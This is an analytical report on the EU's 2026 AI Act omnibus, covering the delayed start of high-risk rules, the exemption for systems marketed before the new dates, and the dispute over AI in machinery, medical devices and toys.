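# The European Parliament and Council on Henna Virkkunen's AI Act omnibus

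## What the Commission proposed and who had to agree

The AI omnibus, a regulation that amends the European Union's AI Act, became law in July 2026. Most of the delay the European Commission had asked for remained after the negotiations.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to amend it in November 2025, before its largest block of rules had begun to apply. The proposal is officially called the Digital Omnibus on AI; an omnibus is an EU bill that changes many existing provisions at once. The European Parliament and the Council, which consists of member states' ministers, then had to agree on a common text. They argued mainly about when the postponed rules should start, about AI inside products that already have safety rules, and about safeguards that the Commission wanted to loosen.

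### The AI Act before the omnibus

The Act's rules grow stricter with the harm a system could do to society. The Council of the EU calls this design "risk-based" in its *Timeline*. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. Companies may put high-risk systems on the market only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots and AI-generated content. One is the marking obligation in Article 50(2), which requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. Most other AI systems face few duties or none. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own chapter.

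A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which the law firm White & Case summarises in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Examples include software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. An exception covers systems that work in one of these areas but do only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, decides for itself whether the exception applies.

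A system can also be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one. Annex I lists those laws, which cover products such as medical devices, toys, lifts, machinery and aircraft. Officials often call Annex III systems "stand-alone" and Annex I systems "embedded". The AI Act applies directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the high-risk requirements bind manufacturers only once the EU has written them into the law for that sector.

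The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, and engineers are supposed to find the detail in harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, a company has to work out what the law requires and then persuade a regulator that its interpretation is right. The system also depends on national authorities, which approve the independent bodies that check some products before sale. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, as Hanane Taidi, who heads the trade association of those bodies, told Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

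Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. By autumn 2025, the standards and many of the authorities were not yet in place.

### The proposal of 19 November 2025

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal itself, runs to more than thirty amendments. These are the ones that mattered most in the negotiations:

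- The high-risk rules would start later, at a time linked to the availability of standards and other compliance tools, and at the latest on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.
- Companies that provide or use AI would lose the general duty to ensure "AI literacy", a sufficient understanding of AI among their staff. The Commission and the member states would encourage training instead.
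- Providers who judged that their system fell under the Annex III exception would no longer have to register it in an EU database. They would still have to write down their reasoning and show it to an authority on request.
- Providers and users of any AI system or model could, exceptionally and with safeguards, process sensitive personal data such as health or ethnic origin in order to find and correct bias. The Act had allowed this only to providers of high-risk systems.
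- Generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 would get six extra months to meet the marking obligation.
- The AI Office, a supervisory body inside the Commission, would oversee AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.
- Small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, would get the simpler paperwork and gentler penalties that smaller firms already enjoyed.

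The Commission expected its proposal to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service. A little over half of that, €222.75 million, would come from ending the literacy duty. The later start of the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million, and the relief for small mid-caps only €2.5 million. The Commission's memorandum gives a slightly different total of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. That range is €136 million wide, the same as the range for the later start, so the Commission apparently treated its other savings as near certain. The memorandum contains no matching estimate of what people might lose if protection against a faulty hiring or credit system arrived sixteen months late.

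The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It argued that its amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options to compare meaningfully. Niestadt points to the Commission's own guidelines, which require an assessment whenever it can choose between alternative options. The Commission's argument looks weak, because a legislator can fix a start date or make it conditional, and can keep, simplify or drop a registration duty. By the end of March 2026, Parliament and the Council had each chosen differently from the Commission on both points.

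The Commission received 513 responses to a call for evidence in September and October 2025 and published a staff paper on its reasoning and the expected savings. Most respondents wanted simpler rules. Business groups asked for a new timetable, but NGOs and individual citizens disputed the need for one, and smaller companies asked for guidance and support tools more than for changes to the law.

A companion omnibus on data, privacy and cybersecurity is still under negotiation. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, and Parliament should follow in February, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

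### Virkkunen's reasons, and how the Commission came round to a delay

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the main reason for the proposal a week beforehand, at a technology conference in Lisbon. Virkkunen told Kroet (2025), in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*, that companies needed standards a year ahead of the Act's next phase, which was due in August, but "we don't have the [technical] standards yet". The Commission therefore had to look at "how we can create legal certainty for our industries". On the day of the proposal, Virkkunen told reporters that "standards, specifications and guidelines" had to be ready before the high-risk duties took effect, and denied that Europe was stepping back from its safeguards, according to see.mv's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The omnibus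 packages also had a wider, more political aim, which was to "get rid of regulatory clutter", as Virkkunen put it in a quote in IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*.

The Commission had not always spoken in favour of a delay, though it had never entirely ruled one out. In June 2025 Poland, which then chaired the Council, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the Act, and Virkkunen did not rule out a partial delay, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, also called for a pause. A few days later Yvo Volman, the Commission's director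 for data, told members of Parliament, "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act." Kroet, in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, took this to rule out any pause in implementing the Act.

Eight weeks later the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules by up to sixteen months. Volman's statement was still literally true, since the bans and the rules for general-purpose models stayed in force and the Commission never proposed an "overall" moratorium. But the high-risk rules make up most of the Act, and anyone who had heard "no pause" in September had reason to feel misled. As late as mid-November, circulating drafts had suggested a milder change, a one-year grace period before national authorities could impose fines. The Commission presented its amendments as minor modifications, without much success according to Agence Europe's *European Commission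 pressured to agree to postponement of application of certain essential*.

Pressure from the companies and from Washington may have contributed to the shift. In August 2025 Donald Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American firms. The Commission denied giving in to anyone, and its stated reason for changing the timetable holds up, because the standards were late. Parliament and the Council, the co-legislators, accepted that explanation and kept the Commission's passage on delayed standards and missing national structures almost unchanged in the preamble to the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

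The Commission justified its changes to the literacy duty and registration separately, on grounds of cost. Neither requirement needed a standard, and the literacy duty had applied since February 2025, so missing standards could not explain these changes. The Commission argued that a single literacy duty for every company was ineffective and weighed most on small firms, and that registration was disproportionate for systems that posed no significant risk. Many members of Parliament broadly accepted the case for more time but rejected these changes.

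### The co-legislators and their negotiators

The omnibus went through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament decides "on an equal footing with the Council", according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Parliament and the Council each first adopt a mandate, which is their position for the talks. Their negotiators then meet behind closed doors with the Commission, in talks called trilogues. If they reach a deal, Parliament and the Council must both adopt the same text before it becomes law.

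Parliament and the Council had a reason to agree before 2 August 2026, when the original rules for Annex III systems would otherwise take effect without standards in place. They therefore separated the two proposals and handled the AI omnibus before the data omnibus.

Two parliamentary committees shared the file, so Parliament had two rapporteurs, the members who draft its position and lead its side of the talks. Arba Kokalari, a Swede from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), represented the internal market committee. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew Europe, represented the civil liberties committee and already co-chaired Parliament's working group on putting the AI Act into practice. In 2025, when the Commission was considering pausing some of the rules on general-purpose models, McNamara called a delay "acceptable" but worried that a long one would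 make the law lose momentum. On taking the omnibus file, McNamara told Duball, in *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*, that "urgency cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability".

The other political groups followed the file through shadow rapporteurs, who speak for their group in the drafting and the negotiations. The best known was Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who co-chaired the working group with McNamara. Benifei had also been co-rapporteur for the original AI Act, as the International Institute of Communications' *Brando Benifei MEP* notes. Press reports in 2026 called Benifei a lead negotiator on AI, but Kokalari and McNamara led for Parliament on the omnibus. Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* lists Benifei as the Social Democrats' shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee. Parliament's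 data on the omnibus procedure, as republished in MP of the Week's *Brando Benifei* (2026), gives the same role and dates the appointment to 28 January 2026.

Cyprus negotiated for the Council, as holder of its rotating presidency from January to June 2026, and had made simpler regulation one of its priorities. A presidency negotiates for all 27 governments, within the mandate they give it.

### From proposal to law

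The omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original AI Act. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* recounts that disagreement over Annex I held up a deal that observers had expected in late April. The omnibus still entered into force six days before the deadline it was meant to move.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
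| 13 March 2026 | The Council adopts its mandate |
| 18 March 2026 | Parliament's two committees adopt their joint report |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its mandate |
| Late April 2026 | The trilogue fails to produce a deal |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament's negotiators and the Cyprus presidency reach a provisional agreement |
| 2 June 2026 | The two committees approve the agreement |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts the final text |
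| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts the final text |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council sign the regulation |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU's Official Journal publishes it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force |

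## When the high-risk rules should start to apply

Before their first trilogue, Parliament and the Council had agreed on how long to delay the high-risk rules. Both accepted the latest possible start dates in the Commission's proposal and rejected the mechanism that could have brought the rules in sooner. Critics' main objection was that a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new dates may never have to meet the requirements.

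### The Commission's trigger

The Commission wanted the start date to depend on its own decision confirming that companies had the harmonised standards or other tools, such as guidelines, that they needed to comply. The high-risk rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to Annex I systems twelve months after it. If the Commission decided late or not at all, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

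If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready, a company selling CV-screening software would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, three months before the latest possible date. A manufacturer of medical devices containing high-risk AI would have had to comply from 1 March 2028, five months before the latest date for Annex I. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to the CV-screening company, because the rules would have applied to it from 2 December 2027 in any case.

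So the trigger could only shorten the delay. It also followed from the Commission's reason for the delay. If companies had to wait because standards were missing, the wait should end when the standards arrived. But companies would have had to plan for a date they could learn only six months ahead, and Virkkunen had said they needed the standards a year ahead.

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli (2025) also argued on the day of the proposal that companies would have good reason to "delay standards even further" and so secure the latest start dates. Caroli had helped to negotiate the original AI Act for Parliament and knew that companies influence standards. Caroli was also surprised that a Commission decision could make a regulation apply earlier, and at first took the idea for "a sort of legal abomination".

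### Two mandates with the same dates

The Council dropped the trigger in its mandate of 13 March 2026 and fixed the latest dates as the start dates, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*. Parliament's two committees chose the same dates five days later, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions, because they wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Because both mandates had the same dates, the negotiators had little left to settle on this point, and the dates went into the final law unchanged.

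The fixed dates let companies plan, but they also ruled out an earlier start. In their mandates, the Parliament and the Council both took the longest delay that the Commission's proposal allowed, which was sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I systems. Earlier fixed dates would also have given companies certainty, but neither institution chose them.

Losing the trigger probably matters little. The trigger would have made a difference only if the Commission had been able to confirm by the late spring or summer of 2027 that companies had what they needed to comply, and work on the standards is slow. Fixed dates also weaken companies' incentive to delay the standards, which worried Caroli, because a delay would now postpone the rules only if the co-legislators responded by moving the dates again.

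### Governments had asked for more time

Poland was not the only government that wanted a delay long before the Commission proposed one. At a ministers' meeting on 5 June 2025, Jan Kavalirek, a Czech deputy minister, suggested a two-year delay to every part of the Act not yet in place, according to Andrews in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López Águeda, was more cautious, supporting simpler rules but not deregulation. López Águeda told the meeting, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

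Denmark took over the Council presidency from Poland in July and kept pushing for a pause. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, argued in October that companies could not comply without standards and guidelines, and added, "It's our fault if we're not ready". Stieffatre reports in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* that Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported a pause. Stieffatre adds that the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, an NGO, held a round table in September with regulators and some member states, where some of the governments asked for a suspension of the high-risk duties that was "limited and targeted, as opposed to open-ended".

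France and Germany, the two largest member states, joined the calls for a delay on 18 November 2025, the day before the proposal, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, argued that uncertainty about the Act was slowing innovation while the United States and China were ahead. The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted Europe to build products first and examine their safety afterwards, according to Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025).

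Stage Olsen and Wildberger gave different reasons for the same delay. Stage Olsen's would no longer apply once the standards existed. Wildberger's still would, because he objected to trying to rule out every risk in advance, and the high-risk rules require companies to deal with risks before they sell a system. The Council's mandate fits Stage Olsen's argument better, because it moved the dates but kept the principle of checking before sale. Its fixed dates also met the wish for a pause that was not open-ended.

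The governments were partly responsible for the problem they wanted time to solve. Caroli pointed out that standards are voluntary, since a company can show compliance in other ways. But the Act cannot work without national authorities to enforce it, so Caroli considered the member states' delays in setting them up "an even more substantial factor" than the missing standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe saw a vicious circle, in which talk of a pause gave governments a reason to put off naming their authorities.

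### Parliament accepted the delay

Parliament looked much less willing at first. Caroli noted that Renew Europe, the Social Democrats and the Greens reacted strongly to leaked drafts of the omnibus. Euronews reported that members from several groups, from The Left to Renew, intended to vote against it. By early March 2026 the shadow rapporteurs were seeking a delay, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The committees' vote two weeks later left little doubt that Parliament would accept one.

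Opponents in November had objected to the whole package, including its weaker safeguards and looser data protection. Parliament could grant the delay and still contest those changes.

The rapporteurs supported the delay for somewhat different reasons. Kokalari wanted "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules" and saw the new dates as part of a wider effort to make AI easier for companies to use. McNamara's support was more conditional. In a 2025 talk, when the late code of practice for general-purpose models had made a pause look likely, McNamara said that companies "need time" and must be told which rules they will have to follow. McNamara also warned that a long delay could make the law lose momentum, according to Duball (2025), in *Navigate 2025*. The committees addressed that worry only by making the delay definite, since their delay was no shorter than the Commission's maximum.

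Caroli agreed that the timetable was in trouble but thought the Commission had chosen the wrong procedure. It could have proposed a "quick fix", a separate law amending only Article 113, which contains the Act's start dates. Caroli estimated that Parliament and the Council could have passed it in as little as a couple of months and then debated everything else without a deadline. By putting the delay in the omnibus, the Commission risked having the original rules take effect on 2 August 2026 and lapse a few months later. Caroli pointed to the EU's omnibus on sustainability rules, on which Parliament had needed almost nine months just to adopt its negotiating mandate.

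The AI omnibus moved faster than that, but Caroli's concern was justified. Talks broke down in April over AI in products, and the law entered into force only six days before the original August deadline. Companies spent the first half of 2026 not knowing whether they would have to comply that August, even though Parliament and the Council had both agreed on the new dates by March. A quick fix to the dates alone could have spared them most of that uncertainty. But it would also have removed the deadline that pushed Parliament and the Council to compromise on the rest, which may be one reason to prefer a single package.

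### Systems that reach the market before the new dates

The strongest case against the delay rests on Article 111 of the AI Act. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the high-risk rules start, the rules apply to that system only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act contained this exemption, but by delaying the start date, the omnibus extended it to systems put on the market during the delay.

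Suppose one company starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027, and a competitor starts selling one that does the same job in January 2028. The competitor's tool must meet the high-risk requirements from its first day on sale, but the first company's tool never has to meet them unless its design changes. Under the original timetable, both companies would have had to comply.

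According to the preamble to the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the exemption depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" lawfully reached the market. Once a company has sold one, it can keep selling unchanged copies without meeting any of the new requirements. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the provision the same way in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An employer could therefore buy the November tool in 2031 and still be using an exempt system.

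| Hiring tool | Must it meet the high-risk requirements? |
|---|---|
| First sold to private employers in November 2027, design unchanged | No, with no end date |
| An unchanged copy of that tool, sold in 2031 | No |
| The same tool after a significant design change in 2029 | Yes, in full, once the design changes |
| First sold in November 2027 and intended for public authorities | Yes, by 2 August 2030 |
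| First sold in January 2028 | Yes, from the first sale |

Critics raised the problem while the co-legislators could still have fixed it. In April 2026, Caroli said in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that a hiring system marketed before 2 December 2027 might stay outside the Act "indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and worried mainly that companies would hurry to sell their riskiest systems before the deadline, because those carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also expected a race to market and predicted that "a large part" of the high-risk systems sold before December 2027 would never have to comply.

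The final text contains two exceptions with end dates. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. AI components of the EU's own large IT systems must comply by 31 December 2030 if they were in use before 2 August 2027. Soares mistakenly gives the second date for public-authority systems. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the text of both exceptions. The Act's bans apply to every system, whatever its age.

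The exemption protects companies that followed the law as it stood when they launched their product. Without it, they might have to redesign a system already in use to meet requirements that did not apply when they built it. That is a fair reason for giving older systems time to adapt, but a weaker one for never requiring them to. The same article gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, and gives public authorities' older systems until 2030. Parliament and the Council could have set a similar deadline for private employers, banks and insurers when they rewrote the paragraph in the omnibus, but they did not.

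A better reply is that providers change their software often, so the number of exempt systems should shrink over time. A provider that retrains its hiring model or adds a new way of ranking candidates may lose the exemption. How quickly the number falls depends on what counts as a significant change, which the regulation does not clarify, as the law firm Cobalt points out. The preamble protects systems whose design "remains unchanged" and withdraws protection after a "significant change", but leaves unclear how to treat ordinary updates. It also refers to units and models, terms that fit physical products such as lifts better than an online service that its provider updates for all customers at once. Until regulators or courts settle the matter, providers have reason to describe their updates as minor, or to put off improvements that would bring the system under the Act.

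Exempt systems are still subject to other laws. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, made this point about AI generally at the event where McNamara spoke, citing consumer protection, tort and product liability law. But these laws mostly offer a rejected job applicant a remedy after the harm. The high-risk rules are meant to make the provider look for faults before an employer uses the tool.

Nobody yet knows how many companies will rush their products to market, and Vranken's "large part" is a prediction without a supporting figure. But the objection holds even if none rush, because every privately used Annex III system that first reaches the market between 2 August 2026 and 2 December 2027 gains an exemption it would not have had under the original dates. For the people those systems assess, the effect of the sixteen-month delay could last as long as the systems stay in use.

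### Where the preparations stand

The Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development later that month, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Companies can use the finished standard to organise their internal procedures, but it covers only part of what the Act requires of a high-risk system.

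By Virkkunen's own test, companies should have the standards a year before the rules apply. For Annex III systems, that meant by 2 December 2026. All but one of the standards were still unfinished six weeks before that date, so the Commission has very probably failed the test again, even after the rules were delayed by sixteen months. For Annex I systems, the equivalent deadline is August 2027.

The way the standards are made has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make their development more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Because much depends on these standards, outsiders need to be able to see who shaped them and how. More openness could slow the work, but the extra time would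 be poorly used if it produced a standard that the public had reason to distrust.

Some of the Commission's guidance is also due late in the new timetable. Its guidance on how manufacturers can combine the AI Act with the safety rules for their products is due by 1 August 2027, a year before the Annex I rules begin. Its guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III rules begin. When the co-legislators signed the law in July 2026, almost a year after the deadline for naming national authorities, they still listed the authorities' "delayed establishment" among the reasons for the new dates.

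The European Parliament and Council did not build in a second delay, so moving the dates again would take another amending law. In the preamble, they told the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time "to avoid further delays". Raposo (2026) questions whether more time was the right remedy, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus "only bought (itself) more time" without changing that.

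A second postponement would be harder to justify than the first, because the co-legislators have already cited missing standards once and another delay would extend the Article 111 exemption to more systems. But if most of the standards are still missing in the summer of 2027, companies will be able to repeat the complaint that persuaded the Commission in 2025.

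## AI inside products that already have safety rules

By the end of March 2026, Parliament and the Council had agreed on when the high-risk rules should start applying to Annex I systems, but not on whether the AI Act should apply to those systems directly. Parliament wanted each product's own safety law to apply instead, while the Council wanted to keep the existing arrangement. The 28 April trilogue failed over this dispute. Under a compromise reached on 7 May, the Act would not apply directly to machinery but would still apply directly to the other products, with a new procedure for removing duplicate requirements.

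### What Sections A and B mean for a manufacturer

AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk under Annex I only if a law listed there requires an independent body to assess the product before sale.

Before the omnibus, Section A, where the AI Act applies directly, listed twelve product laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, protective equipment and medical devices. A manufacturer goes through one assessment, which follows the product law's procedure but must cover both that law and the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

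Section B contained eight laws, on road and farm vehicles, trains, aircraft and marine equipment. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to high-risk systems in these products, and the rest has to be written into each sector's own rules. For aircraft, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account whenever it adopts rules on AI safety components, but it has no deadline for adopting any.

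A move from Section A to Section B does not necessarily lower protection eventually, but the manufacturer has no high-risk requirements to meet until the Commission has written the sector's rules.

The Commission's proposal left both lists, Section A and Section B, unchanged. Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a mandate that deleted Section A and moved every law in it to Section B. The negotiators' comparison of the texts, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows the change. Parliament described it more mildly in its public summary, as making the Act's obligations "less stringent" for products with their own laws. The Council kept Section A in its mandate and asked the Commission for guidance on how manufacturers could meet both sets of rules with the least effort.

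### Double regulation or twelve versions of one law

Manufacturers complained of having to prove similar things twice. A robot maker already assesses its products' risks and documents their design under machinery law, and the AI Act requires risk management and technical documentation again. A Siemens spokesperson said the reform had to deliver on its promise of "stopping double regulation" (Bracy, 2026, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, backed lighter rules for industrial AI, arguing that many products already had rules of their own. Kokalari had already said something similar after the committee vote in March, that Europe should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products" (European Parliament).

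Parliament went further in the preamble to its mandate, arguing that the overlaps could raise costs and put companies at a disadvantage "without providing additional benefits" for safety or fundamental rights.

The largest number in the debate came from DigitalEurope, a trade association for technology companies. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said that getting the Act right would avoid "up to 31 billion euros in unnecessary compliance costs". In the comments that Bracy published, Bonefeld-Dahl did not explain how DigitalEurope had calculated the figure, which companies it covered or over how many years. It is more than seventy times the Commission's highest estimate of what its proposal would save in a year, €433.2 million. The two are not directly comparable, because the Commission had not proposed to move any product laws, but without an explanation for so wide a gap, the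 €31 billion is weak evidence for moving them.

The Council disputed the premise, arguing in its mandate that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. It listed AI-specific risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. For example, software that looks for tumours on scans might miss more of them in women than in men. The maker's clinical tests might not reveal this, but the AI Act requires the maker to examine the training data for bias. The Council also pointed out that manufacturers can already integrate the Act's risk and quality management duties into the systems they run under product law.

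That answers part of the manufacturers' complaint, because they can keep one set of files. But they still have to work out which parts satisfy which law, and in spring 2026 the Commission had not yet told them how.

Benifei opposed the move for a different reason. He said a complete shift would "fragment the AI Act's horizontal framework into twelve separate compliance logics", one for each law in Section A. A horizontal framework applies the same requirements in every sector. If the Commission wrote them separately into twelve laws, a company selling the same camera software to makers of lifts, toys and medical devices could face three versions of one requirement, so Parliament's simplification might well have increased its work. The argument was also awkward for a shadow rapporteur, since Parliament had just adopted the shift by a very large majority.

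Parliament had an answer to the charge of fragmentation. Under its mandate, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would have counted as "essential health and safety requirements" for all the products concerned, and the Commission would have had to apply them consistently, which makes it hard to describe the mandate as simple deregulation. But Parliament also told the Commission to respect the context of each sector, and by leaving "any remaining gaps" for the product laws to fill, it accepted that there would be some.

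On balance, the Council and Benifei had the better case in opposing the move of all twelve laws. The overlap manufacturers described was mostly in procedures and paperwork, and the EU could reduce it without rewriting the high-risk requirements sector by sector. Parliament's case was stronger on timing, because companies already had to plan and the guidance the Council was offering did not exist yet.

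### The trilogue of 28 and 29 April

The negotiators met on 28 April 2026 and talked for 12 hours. The talks broke down around two in the morning over Parliament's demand to move the product laws, according to Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex, whom Bracy cites.

Each side blamed the other. A Cypriot official told Reuters, "It was not possible to reach an agreement with the European Parliament." Kokalari replied that Parliament had voted for a strong mandate and that the Council had to show it was "serious about cutting bureaucracy".

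Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member who followed the file for the Greens, blamed Kokalari's own political group, calling the breakdown "a German EPP coup together with the far right". Parliament's vote on the mandate only partly supports this. The 569 members who backed it included many from outside the EPP and the parties to its right, so the demand was not theirs alone. But how hard to press it in the trilogue was a separate decision, and Benifei was openly asking his colleagues to "explore alternatives with Council".

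Van Sparrentak also said that "Big Tech is probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared for the rules faced chaos. The complaint about chaos was sound. The dispute concerned products whose high-risk rules would not have started before August 2027 even under the original Act. But the same bill contained the delay for Annex III systems, so the dispute left companies that sell hiring software unsure whether they had three months to comply or nineteen.

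Bonefeld-Dahl saw the breakdown as democracy "working as it should" and as a second chance to help industry. Caroli, a former adviser to Benifei, saw nothing positive in it and feared it could cause the omnibus to fail and undermine the work on European standards. Engineers were writing those standards for one set of requirements, while negotiators were arguing over whether twelve product laws should take over those requirements.

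### The compromise of 7 May

The negotiators reached a deal eight days later. It moved one of the twelve laws, the Machinery Regulation, to Section B and left the other eleven in Section A.

The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. For aircraft, by contrast, the Commission need only take the Act's requirements into account. The machinery requirements must offer a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for the other Annex I products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

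industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, objected that the move "is not a technical adjustment". If the Commission does its job well and on time, a robot maker will face much the same requirements on the same date as before, so the unions' worst fears may not come true. They have two good reasons for concern all the same. If the Commission is late, nothing takes the place of the AI Act's requirements, whereas in Section A they start automatically. And the list of provisions that the Commission has to carry over omits Article 26, which sets duties for companies that use high-risk AI, such as giving its supervision to trained people. Workers deal with a robot's user every day and with its manufacturer hardly ever.

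The co-legislators justified the special treatment by citing "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", but did not explain why a robot should be treated differently from a lift. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* points to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. Merz got part of what he had asked for, since machinery is central to industrial AI, but makers of other products did not get the same treatment.

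For the eleven laws still in Section A, the negotiators added a mechanism that was in neither mandate. The Commission can limit specific AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The new Article 2(13) provides for delegated acts, although some official summaries of the deal refer to implementing acts. The difference matters because Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, in this case within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

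It is hard to predict how much the mechanism will change, because the final preamble contains both sides' arguments. The European Parliament and Council repeat in one passage that the AI Act does not duplicate product law, but in another they explain how to remove requirements that a product law already covers. If the Act does not duplicate product law, the Commission will find little to remove.

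### A robot, a medical device and a talking toy

The table compares the three versions of the law for three products, on the assumption that the AI in each counts as high-risk.

| Product | Commission's proposal | Parliament's mandate | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot with AI that stops the arm when a worker comes close | AI Act and machinery law together | Machinery law, including the AI Act's requirements | Machinery law, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
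| Medical device that looks for tumours on scans | AI Act and medical device law together | Medical device law, including the AI Act's requirements | AI Act and medical device law together, minus any duplicates the Commission removes |
| Talking toy | AI Act and toy law together | Toy law, including the AI Act's requirements | AI Act and toy law together, minus any duplicates the Commission removes |

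Unlike the robot, the medical device did not change category. Parliament's mandate would have made the assessment in medical device law the main route to market, with AI Act provisions applying only where relevant, as the Portuguese institute IPN explains in *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026). That could still happen, because the Commission has separately proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would move them to Section B. It told the Council in June that the omnibus does not affect that proposal.

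The toy is the hardest case, because its AI may not be high-risk. The omnibus clarified that AI is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify. The provider determines the intended purpose, and a chatbot inside a doll is meant to entertain, so the toy's status probably depends on whether the chatbot's failure would endanger people or property. A doll that tells a child to swallow a battery is obviously dangerous, but the regulation does not settle whether a bad answer is a "failure or malfunctioning" of the AI.

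Connected toys contain radios. Under the new rules, the AI inside a product no longer counts as high-risk just because the law requires an outside assessment for radio interference. A talking toy could therefore stay in Section A but avoid the high-risk requirements. Its maker would still have to follow toy safety law and the AI Act's lighter transparency rules for chatbots.

industriAll Europe had warned against weakening this definition. The co-legislators did narrow it, but they also wrote in that AI whose failure would endanger health and safety always qualifies, whatever its purpose. That protects people near a robot better than it protects a child talking to a doll, since a robot's failures are easier to recognise.

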